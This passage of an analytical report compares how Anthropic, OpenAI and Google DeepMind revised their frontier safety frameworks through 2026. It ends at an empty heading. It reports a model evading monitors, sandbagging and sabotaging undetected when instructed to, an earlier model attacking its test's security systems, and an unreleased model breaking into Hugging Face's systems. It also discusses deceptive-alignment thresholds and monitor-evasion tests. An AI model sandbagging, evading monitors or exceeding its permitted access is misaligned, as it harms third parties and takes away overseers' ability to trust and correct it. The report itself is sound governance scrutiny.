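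By May 2025 the exception was wider. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. The document's opening summary still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and did not mention the exception. Someone who read only the summary would reasonably have thought the commitment unconditional.

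Anthropic also did not invoke either exception in February 2026. It described careful developers pausing while others race ahead with weak protections, and wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. It used its ordinary power to revise the policy, and withdrew the commitment before the circumstances meant to justify withdrawing it had arisen. The fairest description is that Anthropic did not violate its policy, but did go back on what it had led people to expect.

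GovAI viewed the decision more favourably. On balance, it thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. It valued the transparency that the Roadmap and the Risk Reports add, but noted that both still depend largely on Anthropic's own reporting. Its main worry was that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding enough in return. It thought that whether the update does more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

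GovAI's first point is hard to dispute if Anthropic would not have paused, because a false promise could lead governments to think that the companies had the problem under control. But Anthropic's willingness to pause depended partly on the policy itself. A public commitment makes it harder for a company to go ahead, and Anthropic gave up that pressure on itself when it withdrew the commitment.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

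Anthropic published four more revisions between April and July 2026, but none restored the commitment to pause. In version 3.1 the company added that it would "strongly consider pausing" to improve safety even where the policy does not require it, though it noted that it had already been free to do so.

The main changes were to the threshold for AI research. This threshold now determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the remaining duties to delay can apply, so raising it postpones them all. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives two ways to cross it. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress runs at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help, provided that automation is a plausible cause and could bring still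 greater acceleration. In the company's example of this doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, so models normally improve ninefold. At twice the rate, they make two years of progress in one and improve 81-fold.

In version 3.4 Anthropic made the threshold harder to cross by the second route. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the quickest pace sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work. Suppose a chip shortage halves the rate of progress, and AI researchers then double it back to normal. That could have counted as crossing the threshold under version 3.1, but it does not under version 3.4. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might just continue in that case, whereas it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction makes sense for that purpose, but it also means that AI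 could do much of a company's research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic has now written or rewritten this threshold in five of its nine versions and admits that it has been difficult to define.

Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic now asks whether the model can substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new threshold requires greater ability, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

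The remaining changes concern access to Risk Reports and their internal review. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance were to see the unredacted reports, and separate internal reviewers were to criticise the drafts. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to other cleared staff. Anthropic must still seek internal feedback, but the policy no longer says that the reviewers must be separate. The company explained that, as it grew, some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. However, it must now disclose each redaction in the public version.

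### The main changes compared

The table marks a change as tightening if Anthropic must do more before it can train or release a model, and as loosening if it can do less. Reporting duties that do not delay training or release count as neither, however useful they are.

| Version | Change | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Staff must show that a model is far enough from each threshold | Tightening | Inconclusive tests now count against the model |
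| 2.0 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tightening | Another ability can now trigger safeguards |
| 2.0 | Self-replication becomes a checkpoint | Loosening | It no longer triggers ASL-3 automatically |
| 2.0 | Interval between rounds of tests grows from three months to six; sixfold buffer dropped | Loosening | Fewer tests and no fixed safety margin |
| 2.0 | ASL-3 safeguards described by their results | Neither | Anthropic has more choice of method, but must still show that the safeguards work |
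| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tightening | A further ability calls for safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| 2.1 | No more duty to define the next level in advance | Loosening | Anthropic can reach one level before it has defined the next |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security excludes insiders with access to systems that process weights | Loosening | Anthropic can meet the standard with weaker protection against its own staff |
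| 3.0 (February 2026) | General commitment to pause withdrawn | Loosening | Missing safeguards no longer stop a model, except in two situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.0 | ASL-4 security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Loosening | Anthropic can proceed without it |
| 3.0 | Radiological and nuclear weapons left out of the thresholds | Loosening | Help with them no longer triggers required safeguards |
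| 3.0 | Existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons kept | Neither | Anthropic promises at least the same strength |
| 3.0 | Risk Reports and Roadmap introduced | Neither | They add disclosure and public goals, but a missed goal delays nothing |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic says it would consider pausing voluntarily | Neither | It was already free to do so |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Neither | Oversight improves, but a release need not wait for a review |
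| 3.3 (May 2026) | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Neither | The test of ability is harder, but less damage is enough |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI research must speed up progress beyond its fastest past pace | Loosening | The remaining duties to delay apply in fewer cases |
| 3.4 | Fewer staff see full Risk Reports; public redactions disclosed | Neither | Both changes affect who is informed, not what may proceed |

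## How OpenAI has revised its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, a beta in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it would rewrite the framework again, because an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the highest threshold for cybersecurity. It released Astra in September, still under version 2, which does not describe the safeguards that a model at that threshold needs.

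### Four levels become two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models' risk in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With safeguards in place, a model had to score Medium or lower to be released and High or lower to be developed further. The company called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

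In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the beta version and wrote that it exceeded his expectations. But he found it very vague in places, thought the Critical thresholds were too high, and warned that it would work only if OpenAI followed its spirit and did not game the metrics.

Version 2 has only two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens up a route with no precedent. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it needs such safeguards during development too.

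OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they played no operational part in its work. Medium had been the highest grade a model could receive, with its safeguards on, and still be released. OpenAI had also stopped grading models with their safeguards on, so it no longer needed that limit.

OpenAI now says that rerunning the original tests with safeguards on is a flawed way to judge those safeguards. AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinises AI companies' safety practices, agrees in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Safeguards usually hold when a tester just asks a dangerous question, but a determined attacker will use a jailbreak. Under version 2 of the framework, staff instead write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well each one works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory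 Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI's main reason for revising the framework was that its models were about to become dangerous. It wrote that until then they had been safe to release even without safeguards, because they were not capable enough to do severe harm. It also wanted more automated testing because it was now releasing improved models more often.

### What counts as High or Critical

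OpenAI also redrew the thresholds themselves, and its list of twelve main changes leaves out some of the most important differences.

In biology and chemistry, most of the changes loosened the framework. The beta rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone at all to create a known threat. Version 2 rates such a model only High, the level for helping people with a basic technical background, so OpenAI could keep developing it without meeting the Critical standard. The beta also rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign that more dangerous capabilities could follow. Version 2 counts a new threat only if it is highly dangerous, and then rates the model Critical.

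OpenAI made the Critical threshold for cybersecurity easier to reach. The beta required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, which perhaps no model could ever be shown to do. Version 2 requires the same ability only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". In both versions, a model also reaches Critical if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

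OpenAI split model autonomy into several parts and now tracks only one of them, AI self-improvement. It rates a model High if the model helps its researchers, relative to their 2024 baseline, as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It rates a model Critical if the model is a superhuman research scientist or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. In OpenAI's example, an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3 would take four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 rate.

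The beta's other two signs of Critical autonomy were that a model could survive and replicate in the wild and that it could steal its own weights despite OpenAI's current security. Neither now triggers a halt. Version 2 also has lighter safeguards for High self-improvement. The beta barred OpenAI from releasing a model that scored High for autonomy until safeguards brought it down to Medium, whereas the corresponding entry in version 2 lists only security controls. AI Lab Watch would have preferred OpenAI to require protection against misaligned behaviour when its own staff use such a model.

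Version 2 is stricter than the beta about internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity, requiring safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI deploys them widely inside the company. The beta dealt with misalignment in a single sentence, which required "dependable evidence" that a Critical model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. It did not specify what evidence would suffice. AI Lab Watch considered the new treatment much better, but was unsure whether the safeguards requirement applies to every High cyber model or only to those that can also work autonomously for long periods.

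### Persuasion and the research categories

OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit the framework. Under the beta version, a model was rated High for persuasion if it could persuade people as effectively as someone able to change a whole country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI now handles the risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

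In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much ordinary persuasion, but he did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking the extreme kind. He argued that society could not cope with a model at the old Critical level, and that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. AI Lab Watch thought OpenAI was right to remove persuasion from the framework, though it was still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. Mowshowitz has the better argument about the extreme cases, because OpenAI had itself written that a Critical model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets, and it did not explain which of the five criteria such a weapon would fail. OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation in a separate legal document, its Frontier Governance Framework.

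Five other abilities are now research categories, which OpenAI studies without attaching fixed thresholds to them:

- acting autonomously over long periods
- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in tests
- replicating and surviving independently
- undermining safeguards
- helping with nuclear or radiological weapons

OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these and to share summaries where feasible. The framework also lists a "potential response" to each. For example, if a model is High or Critical in a tracked area and can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards should hold despite that ability.

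Nuclear and radiological weapons were a tracked risk in the beta. OpenAI moved them out of that category because the necessary expertise is classified and fissile material is hard to get, so it cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. OpenAI describes the difficulty fairly, but it is a weakness of the criteria that a severe and plausible danger can have no threshold because nobody outside government can measure it properly.

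### One High model under both versions

Kestrel, the invented biology model, is High under both versions, and both allow its developer to keep working on it if its security is good enough. The versions differ in what the developer must do before release.

Suppose the developer adds safeguards, and Kestrel then refuses all 300 questions in a test about making pathogens. Outside testers spend a week attacking Kestrel and find a jailbreak that works about once in fifty attempts. When the jailbreak works, Kestrel is as helpful as it was without safeguards.

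Under the beta framework, the jailbreak suggests a score of High, which would bar the developer from releasing Kestrel. The refusals alone would suggest a score of Low, which would allow release, but High fits the text better because OpenAI had told testers to look for the worst known case in safeguarded models too. To release Kestrel, the developer would have to fix the weakness or reduce the risk another way, such as by offering the model only to trusted customers.

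Under version 2, the developer would consider how an attacker might use the jailbreak and how soon monitoring would catch it. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success and the developer bans the attacker after ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If the ban comes only after fifty attempts, the chance is about 64%. Monitoring therefore makes a large difference, which rerunning the original test would not have shown. Version 2 is an improvement in that respect.

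But OpenAI does not say in the framework whether 18% would be low enough. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach, and the framework gives no figures for either. It would allow the Safety Advisory Group to recommend release, ask for more tests or propose tighter restrictions.

AI Lab Watch's main objection was that "sufficiently minimize" has almost no content, because any dangerous ability calls for sufficiently minimising the risk. The appendix describes kinds of safeguard and ways to test them but doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. AI Lab Watch also pointed out that the biology threshold is unclear, since a model that helps "novices" might help 0.01% of them or all of them. It called the new framework "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate" in the subtitle of its post.

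It would be hard to set a pass rate years in advance for safeguards nobody has built yet. But OpenAI could have given outsiders something to check by describing either the attackers it meant to withstand, as Anthropic does in its security standard, or how much expert effort a jailbreak should require.

The revision also weakened two checks on the company's judgement. In the beta, OpenAI had promised that qualified third parties would audit its test results. Under version 2, it brings in outside testers if they are available and it decides that a release warrants them. AI Lab Watch called the new wording weaker but more honest, because in its view OpenAI had ignored the original promise.

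OpenAI also changed when it tests its models. It had said it would test them during training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Now it tests before deployment, and tests a model still in development only if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. A model that improves faster than forecast could therefore cross a threshold before anyone tests it.

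### Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI must specify a Critical standard before it can continue developing a Critical model, but Version 2 does not describe that standard, and its appendix gives examples only for High models. OpenAI had expected to update the text in time.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that the company's models had improved from 27% to 76% on hacking challenges between August and November 2025, and that the company was planning as though every new model might be High in cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in this area for the first time, which may have been sooner than it expected.

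Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it promised stricter isolation, better protection of the weights, and monitoring whenever the model worked as an agent. It paused some internal work on Astra and continued other work under the new controls.

OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. Under expert supervision, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a way to run commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. This evidence fits the threshold in version 2. It would have been much harder to argue that Astra could break into "all software projects", so the rating may well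 have depended on the 2025 change of wording.

In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. Its announcements set out two aims, to stop attackers from using Astra for serious cyberattacks and to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself, along with many measures for achieving them. If that counts as specifying a standard, OpenAI complied, because Version 2 does not require it to put the Critical standard in the framework, publish it or settle it before a model reaches the threshold. But this would mean the company was deciding what a Critical model needed while preparing to release one.

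Some of the evidence for Astra's safety was encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In tests of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

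About one in twelve jailbreak requests got past the model's own refusals, leaving OpenAI's filters and monitoring to catch them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could sandbag and sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught. OpenAI stressed that these were mostly adversarial tests and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol.

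Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are both research categories, so these were the kind of results the categories were meant to catch. OpenAI took the trend seriously and promised more research, but its overview did not mention the categories or explain how the findings affected the decision to release. Even if the decision was reasonable, a reader cannot tell what result would have stopped the release.

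### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August, between the first warning about Astra and its release, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two main reasons, Astra and an incident in which a different OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework.

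The incident exposed a gap in version 2, whose rules on misuse and misalignment for High models apply mainly when OpenAI deploys them. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased and still being tested. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all training and internal use in which models had access to tools. For any model at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools. If the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

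This instruction is more concrete than anything in version 2 on misalignment, and it tightens OpenAI's practice considerably. But OpenAI announced it in a blog post, which the framework's revision procedure, including review by the Safety Advisory Group, does not cover. The company could therefore relax the rule without revising the framework.

OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together, but gave no date. In late September it went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The company said it was "working on a framework to codify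 these practices" but did not say whether this would be the next Preparedness Framework or a separate document. Such a rule would affect the pace of development more than a rule about releases, because it could stop a training run before a more capable model existed.

OpenAI did not appear to have released a new version by early December 2026. It linked to the April 2025 text when it rated Astra Critical. Between early October and 9 November, its *Safety* news page listed an update to its rules for model behaviour, new system cards and a tool for stopping AI workloads, but no new framework. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards from research through to release. Version 2 therefore still applies, and it still lacks the Critical standard.

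It is also uncertain who is rewriting the framework. Under the beta, a dedicated Preparedness team maintained it and reported monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board. Version 2 mentions neither the team nor the monthly reports. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

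### The main changes compared

The table covers the change from the beta to version 2. It omits the 2026 rewrite because that has not yet changed the framework's text. "Unclear" marks a change whose effect depends on how strictly OpenAI applies an undefined standard.

| Subject | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a High model | Safeguards must bring its score down to Medium | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Unclear: a better way to judge safeguards, but no pass mark |
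| Developing a Critical model further | Safeguards must bring its score down to High | Development halts until OpenAI specifies safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Unclear: the framework does not describe the standard |
| Critical threshold in cybersecurity | Exploits across all software projects | Exploits in many hardened critical systems | Tightening |
| Internal use of a High cyber model | No specific safeguards against misalignment | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | Tightening |
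| Evidence about safeguards | Repeat the tests with safeguards on | Write a Safeguards Report on each route to harm | Tightening |
| Enabling anyone to make a known biological or chemical threat | Critical | High | Loosening |
| Enabling an expert to create a weak new biological or chemical threat | High | Below High | Loosening |
| Self-replication and theft of its own weights | Critical | Self-replication is a research category; theft of weights has no threshold | Loosening |
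| High ability in AI research | Release only if safeguards bring the score down to Medium | Security controls | Loosening |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Loosening |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Loosening |
| Tests during training | Include one whenever effective compute more than doubles | Only if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release | Loosening |
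| Outside audits of test results | Promised | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants outside testing | Loosening |
| Safety drills | At least yearly | Given lower priority | Neither: they did not decide whether a model could proceed |

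## How Google DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since May 2024, and the document has grown from seven pages to twenty. Version 2.0 added recommended security levels and a section on deceptive AI. Version 3.0 added manipulation as a risk and extended the rules on internal use, and version 3.1 added a lower tier of thresholds. During these revisions, the company also removed its sentence about putting a model on hold.

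Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, as Rijo reported in *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). In October, Google assessed its new model against that version's two kinds of threshold in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

### Critical Capability Levels

Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. Each level has an alert threshold slightly below it as an early warning. According to Google's model card, which the website ConductAtlas quotes, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it, but not the critical level. Google wrote that it was continuing to apply safeguards in that area.

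*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts seven critical levels in version 1.0: two for biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, two for AI research and one for autonomy. A model reached the autonomy level if it could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

Google also listed five grades of security and four grades of deployment safeguards, but did not specify which grades each critical level required. Readers could tell that a model like Kestrel, the invented biology model, would cross a threshold, but not how well Google would then have to protect the model's weights.

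### Security and deception in version 2.0

In version 2.0, Google filled this gap with RAND's five security levels. It recommended the second for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, the third for models that greatly speed up AI research, and the fourth for models that automate it completely. It reasoned that the amateurs who gain most from a weapons model probably could not steal one, but that someone who stole an automated AI researcher and had enough computing power could soon build something more dangerous.

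These recommendations are for the whole field, and Google wrote that whether it adopts the protocols itself might depend on what other developers do. They are also modest. In version 1.0, the first grade above ordinary industry practice corresponded roughly to RAND's third level, as defined in an earlier working paper. Version 2.0 recommends a standard below that level for three of its five misuse thresholds.

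Version 2.0 made the rule on releases stricter. For every misuse threshold a model has reached, Google must write a safety case, and a governance body must find it adequate before general release. Version 1.0 required a safety case only at the higher grades of safeguard. Version 2.0 also dropped the robustness target that Google would have set in advance at those grades, with the aim of keeping incidents below a chosen number.

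The section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control, was new. Google defined two levels. At the first, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that nobody can rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning as a safeguard. At the second level, the monitor is no longer enough. Google had no safeguard for this level and listed developing one as future work.

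*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (AGORA, 2025) explains how a developer would tell the two levels apart. The developer first argues that the model is too weak to undermine control. When that argument fails, the developer has to test the monitor against a model's attempts to get past it and show that the monitor works. When the monitor fails too, the model has reached the second level.

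Google also removed two thresholds. It dropped the one for autonomy because it thought the new section on deception covered most of the advanced risk. The other two companies have also stopped treating self-replication as an automatic trigger. The second threshold covered models that help experts develop new biological threats. Its replacement also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only help to people with few resources. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, does not mention the removal of the second threshold.

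### Manipulation and internal use in version 3.0

Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and severe harm would be likely to result. Google called the threshold exploratory but still requires a safety case before releasing a model that reaches it.

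The company also extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that reach either threshold for AI research. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that a developer is likely to build such models into its own research and deployment, where a misaligned model could do harm before any customer had access to it.

This was a real extension, but another change in the same version weakened it. Under version 2.0, a model crossed the lower research threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 removed the figure and the word "can", so a model now crosses the threshold only once people have used it to speed up progress. That probably takes large-scale internal use, but the safety case is meant to come before such use. The framework allows Google to set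 its alert threshold using data on its own research progress, which would partly avoid the problem. The problem doesn't affect the higher threshold, which covers models that can fully automate a research team's work.

Flynn and colleagues wrote that Google had sharpened its definitions to single out the threats that deserve the most rigorous treatment. Some definitions did become stricter. Google used to compare a model's help with major cyberattacks to the help available from 2024 AI tools. It now compares it to having no generative AI at all, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But Google removed the threshold for models that make attacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper. It also relabelled the deception levels as "illustrative only", so reaching one no longer had any fixed consequence.

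### Tracked levels and stronger security in version 3.1

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are meant to identify risks of "significant but not severe" harm. When a model reaches one, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable before external release, though it does not need a full safety case.

One of the two tracked levels covers the same kinds of weapons and the same users as the critical level, but less harm. Kestrel would presumably reach the tracked level if it helped a novice make a poison that could kill a few people, and the critical level if it helped with a pathogen that could kill thousands. Google does not say where between these two cases the line falls. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's team writing in a personal capacity, also criticizes this omission, though it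 considers the tracked levels good practice that other companies should copy.

The other tracked level, for stealth and situational awareness, repeats the first deception level from version 2.0 almost word for word. Google called this ability critical in 2025, then illustrative, and now calls it tracked. Google's duties at this level are nevertheless firmer than in version 3.0. It must periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including from high-risk internal use, and must add safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable. The GovAI analyst thought this was arguably the most important tracked level to get right, and found its definition notably vague.

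Google DeepMind removed the second deception level, which covered models that can get past a monitor. That level had never required a particular safeguard, but it marked the point at which the existing safeguard would stop working. OpenAI's tests of Astra soon showed that such a failure was a practical concern.

The other main change raised the recommended security for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated team for insider threats, mock attacks by skilled adversaries and a round-the-clock response to incidents. Anthropic had loosened its own requirements on insiders eleven months earlier. Google may still go ahead with security below the recommended level if it judges that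 adequate, for instance because similar models have the same protection.

Google also changed which internal uses need review before they begin. The requirement used to apply to large-scale uses. It now applies to high-risk uses of any size, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research, and may no longer apply to large projects that appear harmless.

### Firmer verbs and a missing hold

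Google's language on testing has become firmer, though it now describes a weaker duty. In version 1.0 the company aimed to test at fixed intervals, in 2.0 it intended to test regularly, and since 3.0 it has said that it assesses each new frontier model before the first external release. Fixed intervals would often have meant testing during training, whereas a test before release can come after staff have used the finished model for months. Google says it also assesses models during development "as appropriate", so it may well test earlier, but it has not committed to a schedule.

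The wording on release has also become firmer. The conditions for accepting a model's risk were only examples in version 3.0 but are requirements in version 3.1. Since version 3.0, a governance body has had to approve every external release of a model at a critical level beforehand, whereas version 2.0 required this only for general releases. However, version 3.1 allows Google to skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if a governance body accepts the risk.

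Google has weakened its language on pausing deployment and development. In version 1.0, it wrote that if a model set off a warning before safeguards were ready, "we would put on hold further deployment or development", or use additional protocols. In version 2.0, the response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no equivalent sentence.

The first version was stricter than its "or else" suggests, because the additional protocols had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security or was released at one without appropriate safeguards. If no protocol could ensure that, Google's only option was a hold. But Google had planned to have version 1.0 in place by early 2025, and it published version 2.0 that February, so the strictest sentence in the framework's history lapsed at about the time it was due to take full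 effect. Google had already used the framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0, however.

### More pages, the same number of thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework has always had seven thresholds, although Google's announcements make its history look like steady growth. Version 1.0 had seven critical levels. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 each had five, plus two for deception or misalignment, and version 3.1 has five, plus two tracked levels. For each threshold Google added, it merged or removed another.

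Assessment and review did increase. These can delay a release, and Google's reviewers must now approve a safety case before the model is released, which gives them a stronger reason to refuse than version 1.0 did. But they decide for themselves what risk is acceptable, and no published test result obliges them to refuse. The GovAI analyst noted that the framework does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Version 2.0 had at least named councils that might approve the response to a warning.

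The reviews also restrict development less than release. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must show that its deployment safeguards work before releasing the model externally. It can keep training the model and using it internally without showing this, provided it considers the weights secure enough. None of the four versions says that development must stop when a model reaches a particular level, whereas OpenAI's framework says this for a Critical model.

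On 30 September 2026, Google temporarily withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Two weeks later it opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Version 3.1 of the framework suits this kind of staged release because it counts a smaller audience as a reason to judge the risk acceptable. It gives Google a way to release a model cautiously but has no rule that would require Google to wait.

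### The main changes compared

The table uses the same test as for the other two companies.

| Version | Change | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Recommended security level for each misuse threshold | Tightening | Version 1.0 set none, though these are only recommendations |
| 2.0 | Safety case for every misuse threshold before general release | Tightening | A governance body must find it adequate |
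| 2.0 | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons added | Tightening | More abilities call for safeguards |
| 2.0 | Deceptive alignment added | Tightening | The first level calls for monitoring |
| 2.0 | Autonomy and help to experts with new biological threats removed | Loosening | Neither ability is a threshold by itself |
| 2.0 | Tests "regularly", not at fixed intervals | Loosening | More training can pass between tests |
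| 2.0 | A hold becomes something a response "may" include | Loosening | Google can choose another response |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Harmful manipulation added | Tightening | Another ability requires a safety case |
| 3.0 | Safety cases cover all external releases and, for AI research, large-scale internal use | Tightening | More uses need approval first |
| 3.0 | Lower AI research threshold requires past acceleration | Loosening | The ability alone no longer counts |
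| 3.0 | Deception levels become illustrative | Loosening | Reaching one has no fixed consequence |
| 3.0 | Sentence on holds removed | Loosening | The text no longer mentions a hold as a response |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Two Tracked Capability Levels | Tightening | Assessment starts at a lower level of harm |
| 3.1 | Security Level 2+ for misuse thresholds | Tightening | It adds insiders and stronger attackers |
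| 3.1 | Internal reviews depend on risk instead of scale | Unclear | Some uses enter the rule and others leave it |
| 3.1 | Some low-risk external releases can skip the full assessment | Loosening | A governance body can accept the risk without it |

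## Clauses that depend on what competitors do

A developer can sometimes lower its own safety requirements without revising its framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all included clauses that make some of their duties depend on what other developers do. Most of these clauses are based on marginal risk, which is the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk other developers' models already pose. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a poorly protected model, a second model with the same abilities may add little risk.

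### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's clause is in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a model that reaches High or Critical in a tracked area without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
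- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- it shares information to back up that claim

OpenAI's reasoning is that a careless rival raises the baseline risk in the world and limits how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it.

OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and it may lower its requirements only in the area where the rival's model is dangerous. But the clause extends beyond releases. It covers models that a rival has developed but not released, and it covers the Critical level, where OpenAI would otherwise have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

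### The clause applied to an invented rival

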